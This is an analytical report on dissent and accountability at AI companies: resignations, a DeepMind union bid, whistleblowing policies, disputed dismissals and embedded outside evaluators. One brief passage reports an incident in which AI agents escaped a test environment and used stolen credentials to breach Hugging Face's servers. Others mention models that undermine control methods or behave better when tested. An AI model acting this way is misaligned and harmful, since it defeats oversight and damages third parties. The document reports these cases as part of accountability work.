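The terms of Coxon's contracts do not seem to be public. He was probably not under a lifelong ban on criticism, since OpenAI had dropped its clause and Anthropic had promised an exception for safety concerns before he joined. He would still have had to keep both companies' secrets.

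Most of what he wrote was opinion, which an NDA does not restrict. The closest he came to inside information was his claim that executives choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but "express fear privately". A very strict reading of an NDA might cover remarks made at work, but a company would look absurd suing over this claim after its own alignment lead had said much the same in public.

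He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He openly refused to continue and explained why, but he did not reveal a specific wrong or a hidden danger, so "conscientious objector" describes him better than "whistleblower", the term many reports used.

His refusal cost him his Anthropic equity, which starts to vest after six months. He told Mills that he left after four. He said that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" with talk of its dangerous power, which is a reply to people who regard such warnings as advertising. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had accused that company of the same recklessness, so he was unlikely to have written the posts to help it.

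#### How Anthropic and his critics replied

In its first official response, a statement to CBS, Anthropic referred to its strong safeguards. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for AI companies to develop the technology more slowly. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

Coxon told ABC News, in *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), that the essay was "a substantial step" towards the slowdown he wanted. The blogger paddo was less impressed. Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, but Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. On paddo's reading, Amodei accepted Coxon's description of the danger but kept the decision about speed for Anthropic.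 Coxon had objected to that because he thought private companies should not make the decision alone.

Amodei may have been planning the essay before Coxon resigned, since few chief executives publish a major policy change within four days of a resignation. The resignation at least made it harder for Anthropic to dismiss the warning as ignorant or extreme. Anthropic has always told people that AI could be catastrophic, so it can't easily attack a researcher for agreeing.

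Other critics questioned Coxon's message, experience and motives. Forlini (2026) complained that he didn't answer the most important question, which was what people should do. This is a little unfair, since the posts suggested a temporary ban, though an ordinary reader could do almost nothing to bring one about. Some critics doubted that he could have learned much at Anthropic, where they estimated he had spent as little as six weeks. He also worked on making models more capable, so he had no special knowledge of the safety work. His word alone is therefore limited evidence, but Hubinger, who did have that knowledge, agreed with him.

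Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long thought that fears of extinction are overblown, accused Coxon of taking part in a planned campaign. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) linked him to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much of the work on AI risk. According to Goertzel, Coxon held a fellowship in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for political technology, and a year later received a scholarship from a foundation that supports the movement. Goertzel concluded that Coxon's fear of AI began before he worked on it and did not come from what he saw there.

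The timing suggests some preparation. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published an article quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post. Paddo remarks that anyone leaving with a message prepares this way. Coxon told ABC that he "wasn't actually hoping for any big response", which is hard to reconcile with an interview arranged in advance, unless he meant a response on this scale.

If Goertzel's history is correct, the resignation is not good evidence that a neutral engineer looked inside and was horrified. But that does not make the risk smaller, and many people take jobs in fields they already worry about. Coxon's years in the industry could still have shown him whether its safety work was keeping up.

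#### What followed in politics

Senator Bernie Sanders said the day after the posts that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He had already been drafting it, according to paddo. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who had tried to stop the states from regulating AI, called Coxon's posts "scary as hell". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that Cruz was co-sponsoring a bill with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune. The bill would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block any model that posed a catastrophic risk, for instance by helping to make biological weapons.

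If that report is right, senators who usually disagree about AI had found common ground, which would be more than any petition in this field has achieved. But the report appeared only four days after the resignation, and senators rarely agree on a new bill that quickly. Coxon probably added urgency to negotiations that had already begun. Neither bill seems to have become law by early December.

The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Julie Menin, the speaker of the city council, had asked Coxon to testify on 5 October. Turner also planned to attend, and the council expected Daniel Kokotajlo. Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were due to face the same council members. Three of the four companies had agreed to come only after Menin's office warned that it could compel them. One of the bills before the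 council would give whistleblowers a share of any fines the city recovered from AI companies because of their reports.

An employee who resigns can therefore force a company to answer questions in public, at least if colleagues back up the story and politicians are already interested. Resigning does much less to stop the work. Anthropic could replace one pretraining researcher, and Coxon's departure removed a critic from its staff.

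### The union bid at DeepMind

Employees who organise can threaten to withdraw their work without giving up their jobs. In May 2026, about a week after Google signed its Pentagon contract, staff at DeepMind in London began trying to form what would be the first union at a frontier AI company. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted backed the bid. That union and a larger one, Unite, then wrote to Google's managers asking to be recognised as the staff's official representatives.

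The 98 percent vote shows that union members were united, but it is weak evidence of their colleagues' views. People who join a union during a protest are the most likely to support it, and DeepMind's other employees had not voted. Google pointed this out in its reply, described the request as being at a very early stage, and said it valued "constructive dialogue with employees".

The staff wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli armed forces and to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also asked for an independent ethics oversight body and for each employee to have the right to refuse work on moral grounds. The wider campaign planned in-person protests and "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini.

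If Google's researchers went on strike, Gemini would keep answering questions as before, and colleagues in California might be able to take over some of the work. The harm to Google would build up slowly, as its next model fell behind its competitors', whereas passengers notice a train drivers' strike the same morning. A short strike would mainly attract attention, but a long one by the right people could be very expensive, because AI companies care a great deal about delays of a few months.

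British law limits what the staff could win this way. The unions gave Google ten working days to recognise them or agree to mediated talks, after which they could begin a formal process to compel recognition. But an employer that loses this process ordinarily only has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and can still refuse to discuss its customers. The law also generally protects strikers only when the dispute concerns their own jobs and working conditions. A strike only to make Google stop working for the Pentagon might not be protected. A dispute over whether an employee must work on a military project would be more likely to count as one about working conditions.

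A recognised union might still help in ways the law does not require. One DeepMind researcher hoped for a seat in the company's ethics reviews or even on its parent's board. The researcher thought staff had never had direct power over contracts, and that protests worked by making controversial projects too much trouble to continue. A union could keep up that pressure for longer than a petition could, and protect members who would be afraid to protest alone.

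Google had not recognised the unions when Nolan reported on the bid in May. It is unclear whether the unions then started the formal process or whether any research strike took place. When Sofia Liguori resigned over military work in October, Google still held the contracts the staff had objected to.

### A right to refuse work on moral grounds

Without a special right to refuse work, an employee who turns down an assignment may be guilty of insubordination, and the company can dismiss them. The right that DeepMind's staff proposed would let an objector keep their job. In practice, the employee would tell a manager which work they objected to and why, and the manager would move them to other work without cutting their pay or blocking a promotion. If they disagreed about whether the objection was genuine or whether other work was available, someone independent would have to decide, such as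 the ethics body that the staff also wanted.

The hardest question is how closely an employee's work must be connected to what they object to. Health care offers a useful precedent. Under Britain's Abortion Act of 1967, nobody has to take part in an abortion against their conscience, except in an emergency. Two midwives in Glasgow argued that this also let them refuse to supervise other staff who provided abortions. The UK Supreme Court ruled against them in 2014 because the law protects only hands-on participation.

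A similar rule at DeepMind would protect an engineer whom Google asked to adapt Gemini for the Pentagon's classified networks, but not a researcher who improves Gemini for everyone, including the Pentagon. A broader rule could cover that researcher, though it would let them refuse most of their job. Even moving to a harmless project might not satisfy everyone. Liguori, for example, was working on one and was still dissatisfied.

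Employees also need to know what they are working on before they can refuse it. Google did not tell its staff when it signed the Pentagon deal, and the military is unlikely to explain how it uses a model on a classified network. A right to refuse would be of little use unless the company had to disclose, at least in general terms, which customers a project serves.

Google's reply to Nolan did not address this demand, but an employer could raise several reasonable objections. A customer that depends on a system needs to know that somebody will fix it at short notice. Colleagues who don't object would have to take on the work that others refused, and might resent it. There is also no obvious limit to what people may object to. One engineer might refuse to work for the Pentagon, another for an oil company, and a third on a chatbot that she thinks is bad for children.

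Most of these problems are manageable when few people object. If two members of a team of twenty refuse a project, a large company can replace them. If fifteen refuse, the project stops, and managers will see the right as a veto over which customers the company may serve. Some supporters would welcome that, but an employer is much more likely to grant a right that protects a few people's consciences. A contract could protect objectors without giving them a veto by letting anyone transfer off a project while leaving the company free to hire others to do it.

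A right to refuse work they think is wrong would give another choice to employees who can't resign without risking their family's security. The employer's simplest objection is that an unhappy employee can leave. Coxon and Turner did, but both could expect to find other work, while many of their colleagues have a mortgage or a visa that depends on the job. The company would also keep someone who was willing to tell it that a project was wrong.

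## Raising concerns inside the company

An employee who thinks a project is dangerous usually tells a manager or a colleague first, and often that is enough. AI companies also run formal channels for concerns that managers have ignored, or that people are afraid to raise under their own names. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for their channels, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published only fragments of theirs.

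### A report at OpenAI

Suppose an engineer learns that OpenAI released a model without a safety test required by its Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for managing severe risks. Under its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI will treat her report as either "misconduct" or an "AI safety concern", and it handles the two differently.

Misconduct means breaking the law or a company policy, including intentional violations of OpenAI's policies on safe development. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm its customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. OpenAI gives noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, so the missing test seems to count as misconduct only if somebody skipped it on purpose, which the engineer may have no way of knowing.

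Anyone who works for OpenAI, including interns and contractors, may report a concern. The engineer can go to Compliance, the team that checks whether the company follows the law and its own rules. She can also use the Integrity Line, a hotline that, according to OpenAI (2026), has been open since April 2024. Compliance manages the hotline and can exchange messages with people who report anonymously. OpenAI says it cannot access the technical data that would identify them. But if only four people knew about the missing test, her managers could probably guess who reported it.

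If a report alleges misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days and normally promises an update within 30 days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and agrees on the outcome with a manager.

OpenAI reviews AI safety concerns, but does not regard these reviews as formal investigations. Its compliance team consults experts and tries to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, the team can close the case without deciding whether the model is safe. This is a sensible way to handle many disagreements, because a company could hardly release anything if each objection reopened the decision. But it doesn't help when the right people have all the information and make a bad decision. OpenAI promises to tell the engineer who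 raised the concern when the review ends, but sets no deadline for it.

Compliance can pass a safety concern to senior leadership or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI may tell the board's Audit Committee about serious misconduct. The policy gives the engineer no direct route to either committee. She can go to a regulator or to Congress without telling OpenAI. Outside the European Union, the policy does not give her the same freedom to go to journalists, and it lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct.

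OpenAI also promises not to punish anyone for refusing to take part in misconduct. DeepMind's staff asked for a broader right to refuse work. OpenAI's promise would protect an engineer who refused to falsify a test result, but not one who objected to a lawful military contract.

### A report at Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) called the reporting policy partial because Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it has not published.

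An Anthropic employee who thinks the Responsible Scaling Policy is too weak has not found a breach of it. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy, as it did with version 3.0 in February 2026, and what was once a breach may no longer be one. For wider concerns, Anthropic has an internal forum where staff can suggest safety improvements, and an emergency system for harmful uses of its products.

Reports of breaches go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer through a platform run by NAVEX, an outside provider. People who file reports can stay anonymous and receive a password for exchanging messages later. The platform is on the public web, so people can use it from their own devices, even after they leave the company.

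In December 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. He had the authority to fix a problem, but he might also have approved the decision that prompted the complaint. Complaints about the officer go to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. She sits on the board, but she is also a founder and the chief executive's sister, so an employee might doubt her independence in a dispute with the leadership.

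### What the other companies publish

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the fullest comparison, grading nine AI companies. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence until early June 2026 and asked the companies to answer a survey.

The table is based on the companies' documents and, where these are missing, on the institute's findings. "Planned" means that Meta was still developing the procedure in mid-2026.

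| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Full policy | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Google's Code of Conduct | Code of Conduct and harassment policy | None |
| Who may report | Employees, interns and contractors | Employees and board members, apparently also research partners | Employees and the extended workforce | Not public | Employees |
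| AI dangers covered | Any risk of harm from its technology | Breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Breaches of its safety framework | Breaches of its safety framework, and catastrophic dangers (planned) | Imminent threats to public safety |
| Who receives AI safety reports | Managers or Compliance | Responsible Scaling Officer | Not public | An internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk (planned) | Not public |
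| Anonymous reports | Yes, with replies | Yes, with replies | Not public | Yes (planned) | Not public |
| Deadline for feedback | 30 days for misconduct, none for AI safety | None found | Not public | None found | None found |
| Route to the board | Compliance decides | No separate channel found | Separate channel for complaints about executives | No separate channel found | No separate channel found |

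Much of the Google column relies on what the company told the institute, because DeepMind has no public policy. Google scored nine out of ten for stating that NDAs and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. A few months later, its British staff were protesting against a lifelong ban on criticism. Even a firm safety exception might not have helped Sofia Liguori, whose complaint was about military contracts. Google has not published its exception, so recruits cannot take it into account when deciding whether to sign.

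Under Meta's planned procedure, every report about AI risk would ultimately reach the executive in charge of its AI work. An employee whose concern was about this executive would have reason to report it elsewhere. The institute also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it kept its policy private because it "only applies to xAI employees". But job candidates, investors and the public also have reason to want to know whether xAI's staff can report a danger safely.

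The institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of large companies that are open about their internal whistleblowing systems. Microsoft is not among the nine companies in the index. An AI company could evidently publish the rules of its whistleblowing system without revealing anything about its models.

### How good the policies are

The institute rated each company's policy on 29 items, each out of ten, and averaged the results. Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7, xAI 1.0, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5 each, and DeepSeek and Z.ai zero. A company scored zero on any item where the institute had no information, so a low score may reflect secrecy rather than a bad system.

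The order of the top three means little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous reporting with replies, although OpenAI's policy describes it. It also gave OpenAI full marks for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, although AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no such channel in the policy. Correcting the first score to ten would raise OpenAI's average by a quarter of a point, almost to Anthropic's, and cutting the second to zero would lower it by the same amount.

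Every company scored zero on some points. None promised to watch for retaliation for a year after an investigation ended, though retaliation may well come later, such as at the next promotion round. None showed that it tracked how well its system worked, or that an outside body had certified it.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has campaigned since July 2025 for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and more than 35 people and organisations have signed its open call. When Anthropic published its policy that December, AIWI counted four of six major companies that still had not. The open call, *AI Companies*, also asks companies to publish results, such as how many reports they receive, how many of the people who made them are satisfied and how many later leave. No major AI company publishes these regularly, although Anthropic has promised to monitor its system through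 internal and external reviews.

AIWI considered OpenAI's 2026 policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. The policy at least partly met eight of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made about the previous version, though OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when it received them. AIWI still found no right to appeal and no clear evidence that Compliance was independent of management. California law requires large developers to run an anonymous channel and provide monthly updates, but OpenAI did not promise the updates.

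AIWI also warns that a promise in a company policy may not be legally enforceable. American technology companies usually employ people "at will", so they can dismiss employees for any reason the law does not forbid. If OpenAI broke its promise not to retaliate, an employee would probably need to rely on a statute as well as the policy.

### Whether employees trust the channels

Employees may not use even a good system for raising concerns if they don't understand it or fear the consequences. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier AI companies and found that many did not know about their employer's system or did not understand it. One person who answered its anonymous survey expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. AIWI gives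 no sample size, so we can't tell how common these fears are.

AIWI has since designed a larger survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI asks them what stops people from speaking up and includes questions about the industry to catch impostors. AIWI has promised a report but did not seem to have published any results by early December.

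*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82 percent of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of being blacklisted and 40 percent mentioned fear of losing equity. But the question covered doubts about a product's accuracy and capabilities as well as its safety, and "AI workers" is a much broader group than the staff of frontier AI companies. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how many people at OpenAI or Anthropic are keeping quiet about a serious safety problem.

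People who report internally seem to face a real risk of retaliation. AIWI cites figures from the US securities regulator showing that about 75 percent of successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their company, as had 95 percent of those in its documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups. If they described the same one, people who went to the company first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not, but the true ratio could be quite different. Part of the gap probably exists because a company cannot punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

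Internal channels also do some good. A 2020 study from George Washington University, which AIWI cites, examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The reports may have helped managers fix problems early, or well-run companies may both inspire more trust and break fewer laws.

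AIWI identified 16 cases in the year to February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. It is hard to say how many of these insiders had tried an internal channel first.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, told Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he lost his job partly because he took a concern to the board. By his account, he had written a memo at OpenAI arguing that its security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights or most important technical secrets. He showed it to colleagues and some of the company's leaders, who mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later, after a serious security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He said the human resources department then gave him a formal warning for doing so.

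OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said the leak was a brainstorming document about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything he thought sensitive. He also said that such sharing was normal at OpenAI, and that the company told him it had dismissed him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo.

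OpenAI denied this. That July, a spokesperson told the New York Times that the company appreciated his concerns but that they "did not lead to his separation". She also disputed what he had said about OpenAI's security.

Both sides agree that he raised security concerns, and he does not deny sharing the document. They disagree about why OpenAI dismissed him. His account would be much more plausible if a colleague had shared a similar document and received only a warning, whereas OpenAI's would be if his document contained something the company had always protected. Outsiders would also need to know whether anyone mentioned the memo when deciding to dismiss him.

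OpenAI now has a formal policy on raising concerns, but a researcher who privately emailed board members, as Aschenbrenner did, would still take a risk. The policy protects good-faith concerns, but staff are supposed to use the channels it lists, which don't include such emails. The board oversees the executives, so it needs to hear about problems they would rather keep from it.

### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

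In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a policy executive who had opposed "adult mode", a planned setting for erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The dismissal came within weeks of her objecting to the launch and raising concerns about children's safety, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She denies the discrimination.

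Here OpenAI and the executive disagree about whether her alleged misconduct happened at all. Outsiders can't check, because discrimination complaints are confidential. That confidentiality is justified, since the man has a right to privacy and people would be less willing to complain if the company published the evidence to defend itself. But it means that whichever side is telling the truth may be unable to prove it.

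Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that this sends a message to everyone still at the company. An employee who sees a critic dismissed has to consider that it may have been retaliation, whether or not it was. OpenAI would have to accept some of this damage even if it acted properly, since it can't excuse an employee's discrimination against colleagues because that employee has also criticised a product.

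### Why retaliation is hard to recognise

The timing of a dismissal, which people often take as evidence of retaliation, can mislead. If an employee raises a concern every two months, any dismissal will come within two months of a concern, whatever the reason for it. Safety staff raise concerns as part of their job, so almost any dismissal of a safety researcher will look suspicious. Timing is stronger evidence when someone with years of good reviews receives a bad one a week after their first complaint.

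A company may also have more than one motive for punishing an employee. Most employees have broken some minor rule, such as discussing work with a friend or keeping a document on the wrong device. A manager who wants to get rid of a critic can look for such a breach and punish it severely, even though the manager would have ignored it in anyone else. Employees can have mixed motives too, and someone who expects to be dismissed for poor work sometimes raises a concern in the hope of protection.

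Records can settle some of these questions. The most useful would show when managers first discussed dismissing the person. If that was before they knew about the concern, retaliation is much less likely. Investigators would also want to know how the company treated other people who broke the same rule. OpenAI holds nearly all such evidence about its own dismissals, including its October 2026 dismissals of three safety staff, who dispute its reasons (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

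To make its explanations credible to outsiders, a company could let an independent investigator review the dismissal of anyone who had recently raised a safety concern. The investigator would need access to messages between managers and contractual protection against being dismissed for an unwelcome finding. The investigator could publish a short conclusion, such as "the company began disciplinary proceedings before the employee raised the concern", without naming anyone or describing the allegation. Such reviews would be expensive, and employees might raise concerns just to obtain one. Limiting reviews to cases where the employee had recorded the concern before the disciplinary process began would mostly solve these problems.

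Statistics from a single company would be of limited help, because few of its staff make formal reports. Suppose 5 percent of a company's staff normally leave each year, and two of the ten people who reported safety concerns left within a year. That is four times the normal rate, but even if reporting made no difference, there would be about a 9 percent chance of at least two of the ten leaving. Figures from several companies over several years would be more convincing.

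Employees can keep their own record of what they reported, when and to whom, and what answer they got. Copying company files as evidence is risky. OpenAI's policy treats taking its documents outside its computer systems as theft unless the law protects it, and few engineers could judge when that protection applies.

### Independent advice

AIWI recommends that insiders consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern, even inside the company. The company's own lawyers must act in its interest, though they may be friendly. An outside lawyer can explain which laws apply and help the employee document the concern without breaching an NDA beyond what the law allows.

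AIWI's Contact Hub puts insiders in touch with specialist non-profits and lawyers who work for free. AIWI also offers grants towards the cost of a whistleblower's defence. Psst.org, another non-profit, supports whistleblowers in the technology industry.

An engineer may also be unsure whether a problem is serious, and unable to ask colleagues without revealing her doubts. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets her anonymously question independent technical experts whom she helps choose. She must not disclose confidential information, but she can ask, for example, how worrying a certain kind of test failure would be in any large model. The answer might convince her that the problem is real, or show her that she has misunderstood it before she risks her career.

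## Outside evaluators and the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

An engineer who consults AIWI's experts has to keep her company's secrets out of her question, but outside evaluators get to see some of them. These evaluators are independent bodies that companies let test their models or examine their safety practices. They sign an NDA, study the confidential material and publish their conclusions. If this works, the public gets an informed opinion about a risk without learning how the company trains its models.

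Evaluators need employees who can explain the material to them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and two of his colleagues. Korbak was a researcher whose job included talking to the evaluator METR. He says the company told him the reason was how he communicated with METR.

### What an evaluator receives and may publish

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company uses evaluators to hold itself publicly accountable for decisions that depend partly on information it can't publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gives an example. To review Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to tell readers wherever its conclusions relied on evidence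 they could not see.

The company normally reads the evaluator's report before publication, and the contract determines what it can do then. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) reproduces parts of the company's contracts with outside testers. The testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and OpenAI checked their work for factual accuracy as well as for secrets. The contracts treated the testers' own results as confidential, along with any output from an unreleased model and the contract terms.

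A company with the right to approve an evaluator's report has much more power than one that can only redact secrets, because it can hold up the whole report, including the conclusion. The terms were also confidential, so a tester needed OpenAI's permission even to tell readers how the contract had restricted its work. OpenAI did approve detailed reports under such terms, including METR's report on GPT-5, but outsiders could not tell what it might have refused.

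### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a safety group, to investigate independently. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) reports that METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had six days inside the company, which critics thought was too little time. METR published a detailed report in late August.

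Korbak was the technical contact for METR during that investigation. Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's side of it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the company's safety team. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed all three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures.

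At first, little else was public. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, called the dismissals outrageous and said OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI would not take a side without knowing what the three had shared and with whom. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to a private safety group, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

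#### The letter of 8 October

A week later the three published a four-page letter, which Forlini describes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), they addressed it to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two of OpenAI's advisory bodies. They wrote that the dismissals and OpenAI's statements about them had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier.

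They specifically denied any misconduct in their dealings with METR and denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about whether OpenAI could still monitor its Astra model properly. They urged OpenAI to keep its models open to monitoring and to honour its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving evaluators "much more limited access and scope".

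Each of them also posted a personal account:

- Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason orally and never in writing. The head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her this access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, which the department failed to do.
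- Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter stated that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded on X the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI accused the three of a breach of trust and, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, and did not link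 the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

The two sides agree that all three worked on safety, that Korbak had an official role in dealing with METR, and that Balesni, by the letter's own account, shared materials outside the company. They disagree about whether any of this broke OpenAI's rules and whether rule-breaking was the real reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI has not published the information it says the dismissed employees mishandled, the rules it says they broke or the findings of its investigation. The first reports of a leak to one outside organisation do not fit Wang's account, because reading an executive's email does not disclose anything to outsiders. OpenAI may have discovered her access to the email while investigating something else, or while looking for a pretext.

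Her account should be the easiest to check. If she asked the IT department to remove her access, OpenAI probably has a dated copy of the request. That would not show whether she opened the executive's messages after she stopped needing them, but OpenAI's access logs might.

Korbak's case depends on what OpenAI had authorised him to tell METR. A technical contact has to answer questions that nobody anticipated, and some of the answers will be confidential. OpenAI's outside testers sign NDAs, so telling METR too much would normally do less harm than telling a newspaper. But a description of OpenAI's infrastructure could help someone steal its model weights, so the company might reasonably withhold it even from an evaluator it trusts. Any written instructions OpenAI gave Korbak about what he could share would settle much of the argument.

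None of the three seems to have sued OpenAI by early December.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Before the dismissals, the leading companies had promised to give evaluators much more access. In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day.

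Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why tests of a finished model are not enough. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that some of the worst dangers arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, as in the Hugging Face incident. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it otherwise would.

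#### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff employee-like access. They have workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require certain redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, such as SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

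The first report under these terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

METR had negotiated the right to say so. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew how much was missing, but they couldn't check METR's judgement. This mattered because METR thought much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations. The report was still useful despite the redactions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes how it raised concern that the leading companies were close to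 letting AI develop more powerful AI by itself, and how some people in the field called for new regulation.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued a month before the announcement that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thought that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would have to withdraw from such work.

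Gyges also pointed out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, which makes Amodei's comparison with banking too generous. A bank supervisor works for the government, so a bank cannot remove one whose questions it dislikes. METR's critical findings and its openness about redactions are some evidence of independence, but they do not show what would happen if Anthropic ended the arrangement just before a damaging report.

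#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four outside organisations, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Outside evaluators work under varying terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's conditions for publishing, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

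Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, unpaid project that runs for six weeks from early December. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI had to approve, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. They can ask for more access, and will publicly report what OpenAI refused. They will study at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but are not allowed to publish results about such models. This restriction is serious because Apollo argued for working inside the companies on the grounds that the worst dangers may appear in models before release.

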